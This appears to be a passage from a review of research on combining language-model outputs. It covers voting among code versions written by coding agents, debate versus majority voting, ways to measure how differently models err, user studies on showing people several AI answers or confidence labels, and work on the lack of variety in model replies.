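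Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 125. Changing the agent system often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which the versions came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

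Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three on an average of 131. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single versions.

If the versions had failed independently, coincident failures would have occurred on 115 inputs, or about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 possible pairs of versions. A group of three contains three pairs and fails when two of its members fail on the same input, so the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs instead of 131.

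Much of the fall from 387 to 131 is also due to one bad program. The version with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and two better versions could nearly always outvote it. Outvoting it is still a benefit, because it had passed the same 200 tests as the others and a developer would have had no obvious reason to reject it. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But they tested only one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it in training.

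For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and discarded the programs that failed three basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means passing every test. They also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the failures had been independent, and what share of that gain it achieved.

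| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| In the same language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| From the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most. Asking for "unconventional" solutions made little difference, which agrees with what Nitarach found when varying prompts in mathematics. These figures may slightly understate how well voting can work, because the team counted a vote as right only if more than half of the programs passed the test. The right output can be the most common one even when half or fewer of the programs produce it.

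No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pair, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-120b, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for programs from gpt-oss-120b alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the best single model before paying for several.

Their results differ from those of Kim and Goel in one respect, because the stronger models' failures had less in common with other models' failures, not more. An examination of about 650 faulty programs suggests that this is because the weaker models repeatedly made the same simple errors, such as choosing an obvious method that was too slow for large inputs, while the strongest models avoided them. On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, a weak model that doesn't know the answer may pick almost any option, so its errors are less likely to match those of other models.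 Whether better models share more mistakes may therefore depend on the task.

Faulty programs can also look more different than they are if a developer compares only which tests each one failed. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault. They used overall measurements of a grid, such as its height and width, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

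### Discussion before the vote

Models can also be combined through multi-agent debate, in which several models, or several copies of one, each answer a question, read the others' answers and revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. Debate could improve on a vote if one model points out a fact or a mistake that the others missed. It could also lower accuracy, because models that have read each other's answers are no longer independent, and a model may give up a right answer to join a wrong majority. The experiments that Pavlíček and colleagues review mostly favour voting. In one, a majority vote over the models' first answers, before any discussion, accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to debate. In another, debate did no better than self-consistency with the same number of replies, and several experiments found that further rounds lowered accuracy.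 One study found debate 1.3 points ahead with the same amount of computation, but the difference was within its margin of error. Debate among models from different families has looked more promising than debate among copies of one model. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more tightly controlled procedure than open debate, and it didn't beat voting either. With the small Qwen in every role, it got 164 of the 300 claims right, or 195 when it only replaced a single judge's verdicts, while a vote among five readings by the same model got 196 right at a similar cost.

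### Finding models that err differently

Company and model family don't reliably predict whether two models will make different errors, so the safest way to find out is to test them on questions like those they will face. A developer with a few hundred such questions and their answers can compute error consistency for every pair of models. Difference alone isn't enough, as Nemotron shows, and the theory of model selection described earlier gives reasons to weigh difference against accuracy.

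Tieman and Markou looked for a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. They had each model write replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different the texts were with a file compressor, software that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}$$

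If two replies compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. Replies that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is smaller. Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters about equally often, so Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled copies and kept only the differences that depended on the order of the characters.

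They then tested the same 38 models on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The excess of shared errors over chance fell from 0.167 among the least different pairs to 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Similarity in meaning alone did not predict shared errors. The association between difference in writing and shared errors was negative on all ten benchmarks but weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and on six of them it could have been due to chance. It is too weak for choosing between two particular models, though it might help a developer shorten a long list before testing.

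## Showing people several answers

Voting and abstention rules compare a model's answers out of the user's sight, but a developer can instead show users several answers and let them compare. The argument for this is that one fluent answer looks certain even when the model could easily have given another. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT sometimes naming Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy. Seeing both answers gives the user a reason to check that seeing only "Japan" would not.

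Showing people several answers works only if the answers differ when the model is unreliable and readers notice the difference. Readers must also reject the wrong answers, which is harder than trusting the system less.

### Restatements, contradictions and choices

To see how a model's answers differ, Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions that invite common misconceptions. They repeated each question, rephrased it or asked whether the answer was correct, and compared 60 pairs of replies. The replies most often differed only in wording. Other pairs had the same main answer with more, fewer or different details, and some had different main answers.

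If ten replies tell the woman in different words to ask a pharmacist about ibuprofen, she learns only that the model is consistent, and she has nine extra replies to read. If some say she can go ahead and take it, the replies contradict each other, which is a warning that at least one is wrong. But if she asks how to ease a sore back without ibuprofen, and the replies suggest heat, a short walk and a different mattress, those are legitimate alternatives and she can choose among them. A reader who mistakes contradictory replies for alternatives may simply pick the one she likes best.

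### How less trust can help or harm

Suppose an assistant answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right. The invented figures below show how a user might respond to single answers and how two users might respond to several. The last column is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected.

| What the user sees | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Good decisions, of 100 |
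| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Several answers, user checks contradictions | 72 | 6 | 86 |
| Several answers, user doubts everything more | 62 | 16 | 66 |

The two users who see several answers each accept 78 in total, down from 94, so they might give the same rating on a trust questionnaire, even though one makes better decisions than before and the other makes worse ones.

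Other measures against over-reliance have often reduced useful reliance too. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, with advice from GPT-4o. They separately tested adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the direct answer. People followed bad advice less often, but mostly because they followed any advice less often. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the reasoning questions.

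### One, two or three passages

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of showing people several answers in a study of 252 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, but their other details were similar. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

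Contradictory passages lowered the AI's rating by about 0.16 standard deviations. Raw comprehension scores were similar, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, contradictory passages raised comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. The comprehension score included giving the true answer to the original question, so it partly measured whether people had picked the right passage. The gain was clear with two passages but absent with three.

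The researchers also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the one that most passages gave. The table combines their figures, and its middle column includes single passages.

| Participant's first answer | Switched when no passage disagreed | Switched when one of three disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, and most passages were right | 36 of 38 | 27 of 38 |
| Right, and most passages were wrong | 18 of 19 | 11 of 16 |

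Disagreement reduced switching to the right answer from 95 to 71 per cent, and switching to the wrong answer from 95 to 69 per cent. Lee and colleagues interpret this as more critical reading, but the two drops are almost equal, which looks more like general doubt than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups are small, and the table leaves out people who saw one passage of each kind, because they had no majority to follow.

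Lee and colleagues also used their data to simulate assistants with accuracies from 50 to 98 per cent. Showing two passages improved comprehension at every level of accuracy, while showing three lowered it unless the assistant was almost always right. Three passages also lowered the AI's rating at every level of accuracy, so people might ignore even a very good assistant. These results come from a single trivia question, and the study did not report whether reading more passages took people longer.

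### Ten answers on one screen

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, went further and showed people ten answers at once. Nineteen people at a university, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question with a single GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colours marked similar sentences. After each format, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system (including how reliable it seemed), and how human it seemed.

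None of these measures differed significantly between the three displays. With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also didn't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so it provides little evidence about reliance.

People in the interviews reacted differently to varied answers, which may explain why an average might not change. Some trusted the model less when the answers conflicted, and one concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. Another thought the variety showed how much it knew. Several treated agreement as proof, and one said they wouldn't even check Google after getting the same main answer repeatedly. Variation didn't reliably make the system seem more like a machine. One participant found the different answers "very lifelike", and another pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times would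 also vary their reply.

One of the four questions was a logic puzzle about three women, two with brothers and one with a sister. It asked which woman has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, the youngest in her family. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce a set of ten answers, eight of which begin by naming Keira, the eldest in her family. A reader who chose the most common answer would have been wrong, but one who read the reasoning could have noticed that several of the eight are self-contradictory.

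### Contradictions inside one answer

Such contradictions can help readers even without a second answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this with 308 American adults, who answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and participants saw one reply per question. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

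People agreed with 83.3 per cent of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations and 69.7 per cent of those with contradictory ones. They rated the contradictory explanations slightly lower, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59. The time they spent did not differ significantly. Since no right answer came with a contradictory explanation, the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have made people less likely to agree with right answers. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the wrong answers to the three questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier to spot anyway.

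Links to sources had more useful effects. When answers came without explanations, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. When answers came with explanations, adding links hardly changed agreement with right answers but lowered agreement with wrong ones from 82.8 to 76.9 per cent. People took longer when they had sources, especially when Theta was wrong (1.39 minutes compared with 0.89 for answers without explanations). However, the sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that assistants provide. Also, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

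### Panels of advisers

If the answers come from several systems, readers may treat them as the opinions of separate experts. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70 per cent accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

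People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. Having five advisers did not improve decisions further. The next table shows how often people who initially disagreed with a panel of three switched to its majority answer.

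| Task | To a right answer: unanimous | To a right answer: split | To a wrong answer: unanimous | To a wrong answer: split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Dissent among advisers again made people rely less on both right and wrong answers. In the reoffending and dating tasks, reliance on wrong answers fell more than reliance on right ones, which is some evidence of better judgement. But unanimous and split panels occurred on different cases, and unanimous panels were right more often, so it was partly sensible for people to follow them more readily. People's confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice. When five advisers split three to two, people's decisions were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

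Readers may also fail to recognise disagreement as a warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. People followed the advice more when the display showed that the separate inputs pointed to the same answer, but showing a conflict did not change their decisions, even though conflict tended to accompany wrong advice. This may be because the display didn't explain what a conflict meant. An interface that shows several answers could therefore make people more confident when the answers agree without making them more careful when they differ.

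### Confidence labels, and a comparison nobody has made

A confidence score takes much less effort to read than ten passages. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested confidence labels on 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI got half of the puzzles right and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the label was the wrong way round.

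Several matching answers probably affect readers much as a high-confidence label does. If so, matching answers will mislead people most on the errors that a model makes consistently, such as the dangerous radiology answers that Wind and colleagues found repeated in most samples.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given some people several answers and others a confidence score or sources for the same questions. Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the tasks, the accuracy of the AI and the measures of reliance all differ. The case for showing people sources rather than several answers is therefore only suggestive, though sources do add information from outside the model.

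### How much do open-ended answers vary?

On questions with no single right answer, the purpose of showing several is to offer a choice, and that fails if they all say much the same thing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies per request from each. To compare replies, they used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *u* and *v* is

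$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common.

Jiang and colleagues report detailed results for 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that ensembles may not provide real variety.

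Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to the same request will resemble each other more than replies to unrelated requests. They measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61 per cent in the original study. The correction leaves some repetition, but much less than the comparison with unrelated replies suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe that comparison as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

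Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. About 80 per cent mentioned a river, and the rest used many rarer images, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. If each answer independently had an 80 per cent chance of using the river, a reader shown three answers would see only rivers about half the time. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so nobody knows how much more varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

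### Asking for a spread of answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to the people whose preferences developers use in training. They examined 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to prefer the more typical one, meaning the one that a base model considered more probable. If α is the strength of this preference and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, training changes the probabilities of equally good replies to

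$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model and γ is 5, their probabilities become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

One way to get more varied answers from a model is to ask for several at once, such as five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. This works because the most typical reply to such a request is a varied list, whereas a request for a single joke most typically gets a stock one. When models were asked repeatedly to name an American state, they kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. When they were asked for a range of states with probabilities, the probabilities they gave were close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text.

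In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and human ratings improved by 25.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety in separate tests. They found that more capable models benefited more, but that asking for too many answers at once reduced quality.

In verbalized sampling, seeing its earlier answers while writing the next probably helps a model more than stating probabilities does. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all the answers did about as well as verbalized sampling. With up to 50 answers per question, a small Llama model covered 88.6 per cent of the possible answers when asked plainly and 89.8 per cent with verbalized sampling. GPT-4o covered 89.8 per cent when asked plainly and 84.3 per cent with verbalized sampling. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking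 a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, got more variety by requesting answers together or one after another than by drawing the same number separately. Separate draws can vary very little. In the 2026 study *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, one model chose the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs.

Researchers disagree about how much prompts can increase the variety of answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* concluded that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to fix the lack of variety in book reviews and code. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write as a poet known for startling images reduced the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could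 be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

Asking a model for varied answers also changes what the differences between them mean. If the woman asks for five ways to ease her back, a wider list gives her more to choose from. If she asks for five answers about ibuprofen and lisinopril, the model may invent disagreement to fill the list, so a contradiction no longer shows that it was unsure. A developer who wants differences between factual answers to serve as a warning should generate each answer separately, without asking for variety.
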